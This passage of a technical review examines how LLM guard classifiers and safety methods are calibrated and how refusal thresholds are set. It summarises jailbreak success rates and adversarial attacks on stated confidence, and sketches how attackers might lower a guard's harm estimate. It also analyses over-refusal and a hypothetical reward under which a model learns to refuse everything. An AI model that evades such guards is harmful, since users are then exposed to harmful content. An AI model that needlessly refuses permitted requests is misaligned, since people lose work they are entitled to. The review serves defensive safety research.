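RLCR needs the model to write out its confidence as a number, which slows a system that has to screen every prompt. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) instead takes as the model's confidence the probability it assigns to its final decision, a single token such as "safe" or "unsafe". The paper studies three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions and content moderation. In moderation, this confidence also gives a probability of harm. If a model labels a prompt "safe" with 90% confidence, its estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe is 10%.

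A model that reasons first almost always gives its decision a probability near 1. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, and the untrained models gave the decision a probability above 0.99 at least 94.6% of the time. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The decision's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label rather than how likely the label is to be right. RLVR can't correct this by favouring better calibrated responses, because the model hardly ever produces them.

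The method sets targets for the decision token directly and trains the rest of the response with ordinary reinforcement learning. If the decision is correct, the target gives the chosen label a probability of 1. If it is incorrect, the target splits the probability equally among all the labels. The wrong label keeps some probability because a target of zero might teach the model to write a decision that contradicts its reasoning.

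These targets start out too high. Suppose a model's reasoning points to "unsafe" and this is right 80% of the time. While the model almost always writes "unsafe", the average target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. The average falls to 0.8 only as the model begins to sample "safe" after the same reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues trained on only 500 examples per task and gave the calibration term a weight of 0.001, so training may have ended before the average fell that far. That could explain some of the remaining overconfidence.

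The table gives their moderation results for the 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on part of OpenAI's moderation dataset and used XSTest to test it on unfamiliar data. "Supervised" means they trained the model to output the correct label without reasoning first.

| Training | Moderation accuracy (%) | Moderation ECE | XSTest accuracy (%) | XSTest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | 0.173 | 83.6 | 0.155 |
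| Supervised | 88.1 | 0.039 | 86.8 | 0.068 |
| RLVR | 88.8 | 0.107 | 86.2 | 0.135 |
| Calibration-aware | 88.5 | 0.071 | 88.7 | 0.064 |

The method is better calibrated than RLVR and about as accurate. Yaldiz and colleagues claim that it also offers a much better trade-off between accuracy and calibration than supervised training, but this depends on the model. For the largest model on the moderation data, supervised training is only 0.4 points less accurate than the new method, and its ECE is just over half as large. The smallest model gains more from the new method, reaching 88.6% accuracy against 83.7% with supervised training. On XSTest, the new method's advantage over supervised training for the largest model is about nine of 450 prompts.

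The comparison also varies more than the training method, since the RLVR models reason and the supervised models don't. Reasoning might cause the overconfidence regardless of the training method. Supervised training on complete reasoning traces would help to separate the two explanations.

### RL-ARC

Lee and Lee built RL-ARC to make confidence more reliable on unfamiliar subjects. The model states two numbers: its confidence in the answer, a, and its confidence in the reasoning, s. Training rewards them as follows:

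reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − a)² − 0.4 × (a − s)²

reward for a wrong answer = −a² − 0.15 × s²

Removing the terms that contain s gives RLCR's reward. The extra term penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The reward does not check the reasoning itself, so the training signal for both confidences depends only on whether the answer was right.

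The extra terms slightly change the best confidence to report. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports about 57% confidence in its answer and about 46% in its reasoning. The best answer confidence to report is always slightly too low, by at most 3 percentage points, but the answer most likely to be right is still the best choice. This slight underconfidence may help on unfamiliar subjects, where models tend to be overconfident.

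| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics (%) | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8 | 0.22 | 46.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5 | 0.18 | 47.3 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

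RL-ARC does at least as well as RLCR on every measure in the table, but the mathematics averages are rough because three of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. Sorting so few problems into ten bins gives an unstable ECE. These benchmarks come from competitions and are harder than the tests Damani and colleagues used, which probably explains why RLCR's ECE is higher here than they reported.

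To find out where the gain comes from, Lee and Lee shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B model's confidences at random among the questions, which keeps the overall level of confidence but removes any link to particular answers. On mathematics, the ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22. On other subjects it rose from 0.16 to 0.19, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that a broader spread of confidence can't be the whole explanation. But on mathematics about three-quarters of the improvement over RLCR remained after shuffling, so most of it came from a more suitable general level of confidence. On other subjects only about a quarter remained, so the link to particular answers mattered more. Even there, the model's AUROC was only 0.54, the same as RLCR's, and its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than that of a model that always gives 50% confidence.

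The results for Qwen3-8B are better. RL-ARC raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.69 on other subjects, where the Brier score was 0.23. This model's stated confidence helps an operator decide which answers to trust.

Another experiment kept only the penalty on reasoning confidence after wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the lowest ECE on other subjects, 0.15. This is odd because nothing in that reward connects reasoning confidence to answer confidence, and the answer confidence that maximises the reward is exactly p, as in RLCR. The model may have learned to write similar numbers for both, or the difference may be due to chance.

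### Adding a reward for refusing

None of these three methods rewards a model for declining, and none of the experiments measured harmful compliance or over-refusal. Yaldiz and colleagues used XSTest, but only to test whether the model could label the benchmark's prompts as safe or unsafe. They report overall accuracy, which doesn't separate harmful prompts labelled safe from harmless prompts labelled unsafe.

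An invented extension of RLCR, which none of these papers tested, shows how a confidence reward could affect refusals. Suppose that the model can also refuse and earn a fixed reward, r. An honest answer earns p² on average, so the model does best to refuse whenever

r > p²

At r = 0.25, it refuses any question that it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Other values of r move this cutoff:

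| Reward for refusing | Refuses below this chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 70% |
| 0.81 | 90% |

These are knowledge refusals, and at a modest r many of them are sensible. Raising r for every prompt is a poor way to make the model safer, because harmful requests are not necessarily hard to answer. Over-refusal rises sharply, and the harmful requests that the model can answer best are the last ones it refuses. For example, if the model has a 95% chance of correctly explaining how to defeat a lock, answering earns 0.90 on average, so it refuses only if r is higher than 0.90. At that r, it also refuses every harmless question on which it is less than about 95% sure.

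The reward therefore has to depend on harm. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful, and let c be a penalty for answering a harmful request. The model should refuse when

r > p² − h × c

With r at 0.25 and c at 10, the model now refuses the question about the lock once h exceeds 6.5%. For a request with h at 0.1%, the cutoff for knowledge refusals rises only from 50% to 51%. Raising c makes the model more cautious about requests that might do harm and has little effect on the rest, provided the model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

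An operator would also want to see h, the model's probability of harm. The model could state it as a second probability, with a separate Brier penalty scored against a harm label. The average penalty for an honest report is h × (1 − h) whether the model answers or refuses, so it wouldn't distort that choice. The harm labels would depend on the operator's policy.

Training could still go wrong if the refusal reward, r, were added too early. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 39.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly. If it had that chance of being right on every question, answering would earn at most 0.16 on average. With r at 0.25, refusing would earn more, so the model would learn to refuse everything before it learned to answer. A developer could avoid this by training for accuracy first and adding the refusal reward later. Training a model to admit ignorance could also make it needlessly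 refuse more requests on safety grounds, as Son and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B.

### Confidence under attack

A model whose stated confidence is calibrated on ordinary questions may not stay calibrated when someone chooses questions to mislead it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests this on medical questions, common misconceptions and questions that require several steps of reasoning. The main models tested were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both released before 2025, so the results describe older models. Some of the attacks changed a prompt slightly while keeping its meaning, and others added text designed to lower the model's stated confidence.

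The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers. In the worst case, they changed every answer that had been correct. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

If new wording makes a model more likely to err, its confidence should fall. But a change that keeps the meaning shouldn't make a reliable model err, so attacks that use such changes expose a weakness in the model's answers as well as in its confidence.

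An attack that lowers a model's stated confidence can cause needless refusals, but it doesn't get harmful help out of the model. If an operator withholds answers with a stated confidence below 50%, an attack that cuts confidence by 30%, from 60% to 42%, makes the system refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. To get harmful help, an attacker would need to lower the stated probability of harm instead. Obadinma and Zhu studied confidence in answers, so their results don't show how easy that would be. The papers on RLCR, calibration-aware training and RL-ARC report no comparable attacks on their models.

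### Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment

If small changes in wording alter a model's output, the model should at least express doubt. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a score:

score = S − λ × H

S is sensitivity, the average difference between the model's output probabilities for a prompt and for reworded versions with the same meaning. H is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one output and high when it spreads the probability over many. λ sets their relative weight. In one of Hiremath and Hiremath's examples, a model has a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02. With λ at 1, the score is 0.32, a sign that the model is much more confident than its unstable output justifies. After training, sensitivity is 0.11 and entropy is 0.14, which gives a score of −0.03.

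The training loss has three parts:

loss = task error + α × average sensitivity + β × average of max(0, score)

The middle term makes the output more stable, and the last term raises uncertainty where the output remains unstable. A negative score adds nothing to the loss, so only the task error discourages unnecessary uncertainty. In use, the model declines to answer if the score exceeds a threshold. Computing the score takes about four extra runs of the model on reworded prompts.

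On question answering, Hiremath and Hiremath report that training raised accuracy on reworded questions from 61.8% to 73.1% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.142 to 0.058. Temperature scaling, which corrects a model's confidence after training with a single number, lowered ECE to 0.071 but left accuracy unchanged. These figures are weak evidence because the paper names neither the model nor the datasets, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment.

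The theory doesn't make up for this. Hiremath and Hiremath claim to prove that the score limits a model's risk under the worst rewording. In the proof, they assume that λ × H is at least as large as another quantity, then treat −λ × H as at least as large as the negative of that quantity, but negating both sides should reverse the inequality. They also replace the largest change that any rewording causes with the average change, which is smaller and so can't provide an upper limit. The score may still be a useful warning sign, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it limits the risk.

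The method has a more basic limitation as a defence. A model that helps with a harmful request in the same way however the user words it is stable and confident, so its score is low and the system answers. Hiremath and Hiremath measured neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal, and they acknowledge that the score doesn't detect cases where the meaning of a prompt changes but the output doesn't. Many needless refusals are of this kind. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a background process as firmly as it refuses to explain how to kill a person can also get a low score.

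## Classifiers that estimate the probability of harm

An operator usually gets the probability that a request is harmful from a guard classifier. Most current guards are language models trained to write a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", for a prompt or response. The guard assigns the label a probability, which the operator can compare with a threshold based on how bad each kind of error would be, but this comparison is useful only if the guard is calibrated.

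### From token scores to a probability

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To get a probability of harm, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the scores of the two label tokens, u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and convert them:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s))

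The probability of harm depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 3 gives 95%, a gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of −2.5 gives 8%.

Temperature scaling corrects these probabilities by dividing every gap by the same positive number, T:

corrected P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − s)/T)

A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them further from 50%. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Every gap shrinks or grows in the same proportion, so the ranking of prompts stays the same. No gap changes sign, so the guard's labels and accuracy don't change either.

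Refusals can still change if the operator's threshold isn't 50%. Setting T to 2 raises the estimated probability of harm for the prompt with a gap of −2.5 from 8% to 22%. A system with a threshold of 10% would answer that prompt before the correction and refuse it afterwards.

Elkan's adjustment for traffic with a smaller share of harmful prompts amounts to adding a constant to every gap, about −2.9 when the share falls from 50% to 5%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only multiplies each gap, which leaves a gap of zero unchanged. Platt scaling, which Chang and colleagues used, fits both a multiplier and a constant.

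### How well calibrated the guards of 2024 were

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards from 2023 and 2024 on 12 datasets. Six could judge prompts, and all nine could judge responses. The best-calibrated guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4%, and the worst, the original Llama Guard, had 28.5%. For responses, the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. On ordinary prompts, WildGuard and two Llama Guard models gave most of their labels a confidence between 90% and 100%, far more than their accuracy justified.

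This ECE compares a guard's confidence in its chosen label with how often the label is right, so it can miss errors in the probability of harm. Suppose a guard labels 200 prompts, each with 90% confidence. It labels 100 "unsafe", all correctly, and the other 100 "safe", 80 of them correctly. Overall, 90% of the labels are correct, so the ECE is zero. But the guard gives each prompt it labels "safe" a 10% probability of being harmful, and 20% of those prompts are harmful.

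On prompts written by automated jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had the highest F1 score of any guard, 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence that a guard can classify well and still report unreliable confidence. If both scores describe the same labels, most of the ECE must come from correct labels to which WildGuard gave too little confidence. An F1 score of 92.8% implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, and overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to the ECE, because confidence never exceeds 100%. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21.5 points. A temperature above 1, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would make this underconfidence worse.

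Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 9.2% on responses that Qwen wrote under attack and 37.3% on those from Koala, an older model.

Two small experiments suggest why the guards were unreliable. When the whole prompt was the single word "unsafe", the original Llama Guard gave it an 18% chance of being safe, compared with 76% for a blank prompt. In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. Its estimate depended largely on the prompt instead of the response. An evaluator using such a guard to score attacks could count a model's refusal as a successful attack.

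### Where corrections helped and failed

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling and two methods that need no labelled examples. Contextual calibration runs the guard on a blank input and treats any tilt towards one label as bias. It then divides each label's probability on a real input by that label's probability on the blank one. Batch calibration is similar, but uses the average over a batch of real inputs instead of the blank. The table gives average ECE in per cent for some of the guards.

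| Guard and text judged | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

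Temperature scaling lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for eight of the nine guards when they classified responses, but raised it for MD-Judge, the best calibrated of them. It helped little on prompts. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and then included XSTest in the average. For the original Llama Guard, XSTest accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement on prompts, and ECE fell by only 0.7 points on average across the other six datasets. An operator should therefore fit the temperature on examples from their own traffic.

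Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts but made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, and the method divides its probabilities by the ones it gives that blank prompt. This multiplies the odds of harm by about 200, raising a 1% probability of harm to 67%. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell almost to zero on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. The correction mostly made WildGuard call more prompts unsafe, which looks like better calibration only on a test without harmless prompts.

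Batch calibration raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of all six guards on prompts. The method treats a guard's average output as bias and corrects for it, but a guard should mostly output "unsafe" when every prompt in the batch is harmful. On HarmBench, the correction raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%.

Later guards differ mainly in what input they take and when they classify it. Qwen3Guard has a version that checks a response while the model writes it, PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard reasons before it gives a label. Reasoning may make the probabilities less useful. Yaldiz and colleagues found that models that reason first give their final label a probability near 1 almost regardless of whether the label is correct.

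### ProbGuard: predicting how a response will turn out

A guard that acts after the first few words of a response, rather than waiting for all of it, has to predict what will follow. The same opening words may lead to harmful instructions or to a warning. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to estimate the probability that the finished response will be unsafe.

ProbGuard reads the user's prompt and the model's output probabilities for the first few tokens of the response. At each step it takes the 50 most likely tokens, including those the model didn't choose. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so ProbGuard converts each candidate to text and then to its own tokens. It looks up each candidate's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and averages the embeddings into one per step, giving more weight to likelier candidates. The method needs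 the protected model's output probabilities but not its internal activations.

The target probabilities come from letting the model finish its response many times. For each opening, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens, and a classifier they call CalibEval labelled each one safe or unsafe. If it labels four of the 16 unsafe, the target is 0.25. They then trained ProbGuard, which starts from Qwen3-8B, to minimise

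loss = −[target × log(prediction) + (1 − target) × log(1 − prediction)]

This loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so training directly rewards accurate probabilities. In use, ProbGuard stops the response if its prediction exceeds a threshold. In the main tests, ProbGuard makes its prediction after ten tokens and uses the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of examples.

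The table compares ProbGuard with four of its 13 rivals. The calibration figures are averages over three protected models and three datasets. Attack success is the average over six jailbreak methods and two sets of 100 harmful prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model and GPT-5 as the judge.

| Guard | Brier score | ECE | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 2.4 |
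| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 0.203 | 0.230 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.148 | 0.134 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.142 | 0.131 | 9.4 |
| ProbGuard | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.8 |

ProbGuard has the best score in every column, but the calibration comparison is unfair to its rivals. They were built to classify text as safe or unsafe, but the test scores them on whether the model will go on to write unsafe text. If a user makes a harmful request and the model is about to refuse, a guard that reports a high probability of harm may be right about the request and still score badly. This may be why Llama Guard 3 has the worst calibration in the table but blocks attacks better than the other three rivals. A fairer test would first fit a temperature or Platt correction for each rival on the same targets.

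One of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the training targets matter more than the extra information about unchosen tokens. They trained a version of ProbGuard that reads only the tokens the model wrote. With Qwen3-8B on the PKU dataset, this version had a Brier score of 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full ProbGuard and 0.115 for the best rival. Its ECE was slightly better than the full ProbGuard's, at 0.018 against 0.025. The full probabilities helped more when the protected model was Llama-3-8B, where they lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.028.

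These Brier scores are also not comparable with ordinary ones, because they measure the distance from a target such as 0.25 instead of from an outcome of 0 or 1. On cases with a 25% risk, a perfect forecaster would get an ordinary Brier score of about 0.19 but could score close to zero on this test.

CalibEval labels the continuations for both training and testing, so its mistakes count as correct labels in both. On the PKU data, it recognised 94.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates held everywhere, a response with a true risk of 1% would have an average target of 6.7%. The error is probably smaller for plain refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe, but it could matter to an operator who sets a low threshold.

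The low attack success rate may also be partly due to a strict threshold. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and didn't report an over-refusal rate, so their results don't show how often it interrupts a harmless answer. They also didn't test an adaptive attack, such as one that makes the opening of a response look harmless.

### SEAT: adding up risk while the model writes

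A guard that checks each token separately can overreact to one alarming word, such as "kill" in an answer about stopping a computer process. SEAT, from Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, smooths the risk over the whole response instead. While the model writes four drafts in parallel, a separate reward model scores the safety of each likely next token. The risk at each step is

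step risk = sum over likely tokens of (probability of the token × (1 − its safety score))

SEAT then updates a running total for each draft:

smoothed risk = 0.8 × previous smoothed risk + 0.2 × step risk

If the smoothed risk is 0.1 and an alarming word raises the step risk to 0.9, the smoothed risk rises only to 0.26, and it falls again if the next words are harmless. If the step risk stays at 0.9, the smoothed risk reaches 0.57 after four tokens. Smoothing therefore briefly delays the system's reaction to real harm.

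SEAT converts the smoothed risk into a safety score that also reflects how each draft compares with the other three. It refuses when all four drafts score below 0.75. Otherwise it finishes writing and returns the safest draft. The score is not a probability, and Tan and colleagues report neither ECE nor a Brier score, so "calibrating" in their title refers to adjusting refusals.

The main tests of SEAT used two models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna with SEAT, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded 0% to 6% of the time, and the system refused 3% of harmless XSTest prompts and 9% of OR-Bench prompts. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that also acts while the model is writing its response, held attack success to 4% or less but refused 62% of the XSTest prompts and 100% of the OR-Bench prompts. On Llama-2, SEAT refused 26% of OR-Bench prompts. For XSTest, two tables in the paper give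 different refusal rates, 10% and 6%.

Llama Guard 3 1B, which judged whether attacks succeeded, is from the same family as the model from which SEAT's reward model was developed. The two may share blind spots, and the guard would count an attack that exploited one as a failure. This is less of a concern because Qwen3-30B, a judge from another family, also rated the responses as safe.

The threshold matters a great deal. Tan and colleagues varied it on two test sets they had not used before: 100 jailbreak prompts from ReNeLLM and 300 harmless prompts from OKTest.

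| Threshold | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 17 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 38 | 0 |

The default of 0.75 works well on these new prompts, which is good evidence that it wasn't fitted too closely to the original ones. But raising it by only 0.05 quadruples over-refusal. Since the score isn't a probability, an operator can't calculate the right setting from how bad each of the two errors is and has to find it by testing.

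The same sensitivity complicates an experiment in which removing the comparison between drafts raised refusals on XSTest from 3% to 41%. By Tan and colleagues' formula, the comparison can only raise the safest draft's score, so removing it while keeping the threshold at 0.75 makes the system stricter. A fair test of their conclusion that the comparison helps to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would need a new threshold for the version without the comparison.

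Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that smoothing gives a tighter limit on attack success for the same rate of needless refusals, but it guarantees nothing at SEAT's settings. The average step risk they measured on harmless prompts was 0.43. Under the proof, needless refusals are guaranteed to stay below 5% only if the risk threshold is at least 1.25. Risk can never exceed 1, so a system with that threshold would never refuse anything. The case for smoothing therefore depends on the experiments.

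### Refusal costs on real traffic

Refusal rates on XSTest and OR-Bench don't show how many ordinary users a guard will refuse. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples from it. One classifier screens prompts. Another checks the response as it is generated and, much like ProbGuard, estimates at each token how likely the complete response is to be harmful.

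On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses a low-compute check on the model's activations to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Its refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%.

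The first figure is an increase over the unguarded model and the second is a share of all traffic, so they don't measure exactly the same thing. Both may also include some correct refusals. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If 100 of the million requests were harmful and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be needless.

These rates are far below SEAT's 3% to 26%, but the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers are better at telling harmful prompts from ones that only sound alarming, because most real traffic contains nothing alarming and the classifiers focus on a few severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. A chemistry teacher's over-refusal rate could be many times the average. Neither set of rates measures calibration.

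### Blocking a request or advising the model

A guard's mistakes cause fewer needless refusals if the main model can overrule the guard. In Huang, Zhuang and colleagues' *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a guard called GuardAdvisor writes a label and a short explanation. If it flags a concern, the system adds the explanation to the user's prompt, and the main model decides how to respond. This added about 2% to 10% to the response time when harmful prompts made up 0.1% to 10% of the traffic.

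Huang and colleagues compared several guards on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless prompts. If an operator used the labels to block prompts outright, the error rates would be:

| Guard | Harmless prompts blocked (%) | Harmful prompts missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 35.7 | 5.8 |
| WildGuard | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Granite Guardian | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| GuardAdvisor | 4.9 | 14.1 |

GuardAdvisor's reported error rates are slightly overstated, because a correct label with an inconsistent explanation counts as wrong. After training only on labelled examples, the model wrongly flagged 31.0% of harmless prompts and missed 2.2% of harmful ones. Reinforcement learning on a more varied and balanced set of prompts then sharply cut false alarms to a low rate, but the model missed more harmful prompts.

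The paper says that GuardAdvisor's advice reduces over-refusal while maintaining safety, but it reports neither an over-refusal rate nor an attack success rate for the complete system. Its only evidence on over-refusal is two example conversations. The experiments on response quality cover harmless prompts with spelling noise or questions that the model can't answer reliably. Another model judged GPT-4o-mini's response to be better with the advice on 63% of the noisy prompts and 69% of the others.

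Advice and blocking differ only on the prompts that the guard flags. Let b be the share of flagged harmful prompts that the model helps with despite the advice, and q the share of wrongly flagged harmless prompts that it refuses because of the advice. Compared with a hard block, advice has these effects:

increase in attack success = share of harmful prompts flagged × b

reduction in over-refusal = share of harmless prompts flagged × (1 − q)

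For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, that a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and that q is 40%. GuardAdvisor flags about 43 harmful prompts and 47 harmless ones. Compared with a hard block, advice prevents 28 needless refusals, which are together about as bad as three harmful answers. A hard block is therefore better if the model disregards the advice on more than about 7% of the flagged harmful prompts.

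With Llama Guard 4, which flags about 339 harmless prompts, advice prevents 203 needless refusals and remains the better choice until b reaches 48%. Advice therefore makes most sense when the guard is overcautious and the model is hard to manipulate. The value of b is likely to be highest in a jailbreak, because the model still reads the attacker's prompt, which may lead it to disregard the warning.

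Huang and colleagues prove that advice adds at most b to the risk left by a hard block. The added risk is zero if the system forces the model to refuse every flagged prompt, but the advice is then equivalent to a hard block. They argue that b should be tiny because an explanation makes the first words of a refusal much likelier, but they don't measure it. For a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary, their formula guarantees a b below 1% only if the logit of the refusal's first token is at least 16 higher than that of every other token.

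An operator could also combine the two approaches by blocking prompts with a high probability of harm and attaching advice to doubtful ones. GuardAdvisor's label isn't enough for this because it doesn't distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones. The operator would need a calibrated probability and two thresholds, one for advice and a higher one for blocking.

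## Setting refusal thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator can set a refusal threshold by weighing the harm of answering a harmful prompt against the harm of refusing a harmless one, but this requires scores that are accurate probabilities. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from an acceptable error rate. It requires only held-out examples that resemble the prompts the system will receive, and a score that tends to be higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

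### Conformal calibration

Suppose an operator scores 99 harmful prompts that played no part in building the scorer. The system allows a new prompt only if its harm score is below the fifth-lowest of those 99 scores. If a new harmful prompt comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It passes only if it takes one of the five lowest places, which happens with probability at most 5%.

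With n harmful prompts and a limit of α, the operator calculates

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

and allows a new prompt only if its score is below the k-th lowest. A new harmful prompt then passes with probability at most k / (n + 1). At a limit of 5%, the method needs at least 19 harmful prompts, because with fewer k is zero.

This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores need not be calibrated probabilities and can come from a guard such as ProbGuard or from a simple probe.

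The 5% is an average over all the samples of 99 prompts that the operator might have collected. Any one sample may contain too few low-scoring harmful prompts. The true pass rate at the chosen threshold has about a 44% chance of being above 5% and about a 5% chance of being above 9%. An operator who wants to be 90% sure that the true rate is at most 5% has to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

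The guarantee also limits only how many harmful prompts the system accepts, not how many harmless ones it refuses. The second number depends on how far the scores of harmless and harmful prompts overlap. If the fifth-lowest harmful score is 0.3, the system refuses every harmless prompt that scores 0.3 or more, which could be 2% of them or 40%. Even random scores satisfy the guarantee, but the system then refuses about 95% of all prompts.

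The operator can limit needless refusals in the same way, with a second threshold based on the scores of harmless prompts. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap a lot, no single threshold meets both limits, and the system needs another way to handle prompts that score between the two thresholds. RISA, which inspects a model's first response, leaves that response unchanged.

### How RISA decides

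Chang and colleagues designed RISA for operators who don't want to retrain their model. The model first writes a response as usual, and a text detector records whether it is a refusal. RISA then scores the prompt.

Fixed rules handle the clearest cases. Each rule matches a pattern in the prompt and assigns a score of 0.05 for a harmless context or 0.95 for a harmful request. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority sets the score. Rules for direct signs of a harmful request have higher priority than rules for weaker signs of a harmless context.

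If no rule matches, a linear probe reads the activations at the prompt's last token in the model's final layer. Chang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model on 588 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones that sound harmful. Platt scaling then converts the probe's raw score, z, into a probability:

P(should refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × z + b))

The numbers a and b come from 175 labelled prompts that the probe has not seen. For example, if a is 1.5 and b is −0.5, a raw score of 2 becomes 92% and a raw score of 0 becomes 38%. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the prompts in the same order, so it doesn't affect a conformal threshold based on probe scores alone. RISA needs it because the probe's scores share a scale with the fixed scores of the rules.

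RISA also checks whether the activations resemble the probe's training data. It divides their distance from the training average in each dimension by the usual spread in that dimension, then averages the squares of the results. If this average is above the 99th percentile for the 175 prompts, RISA ignores the probe and keeps the model's first response.

A further 175 prompts, 100 harmful and 75 harmless, set the two thresholds, each with a limit of 5%. If all of them pass the check on activations, the allow threshold lies just below the fifth-lowest harmful score and the refuse threshold just above the third-highest harmless score. When the scorer separates the two groups well, these thresholds can come out in the wrong order. RISA then swaps them, which makes both stricter than the limits require. For Qwen3-4B, the final thresholds were 0.57 and 0.70. RISA combines them with the first response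 as follows:

| First response | Score at or below the allow threshold | Score in between | Score at or above the refuse threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Write a new response | Keep | Keep |
| Answer | Keep | Keep | Replace with a fixed refusal |

To write a new response, the same model answers the prompt again with added safety guidance.

The two 5% limits apply to the scores, not to the final responses. A harmful prompt that scores between the thresholds still gets an answer if the model answered it the first time. For example, Qwen3-4B answered 27 of XSTest's 100 harmful prompts, and RISA replaced 20 of those answers with refusals but kept the other seven.

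### RISA's results

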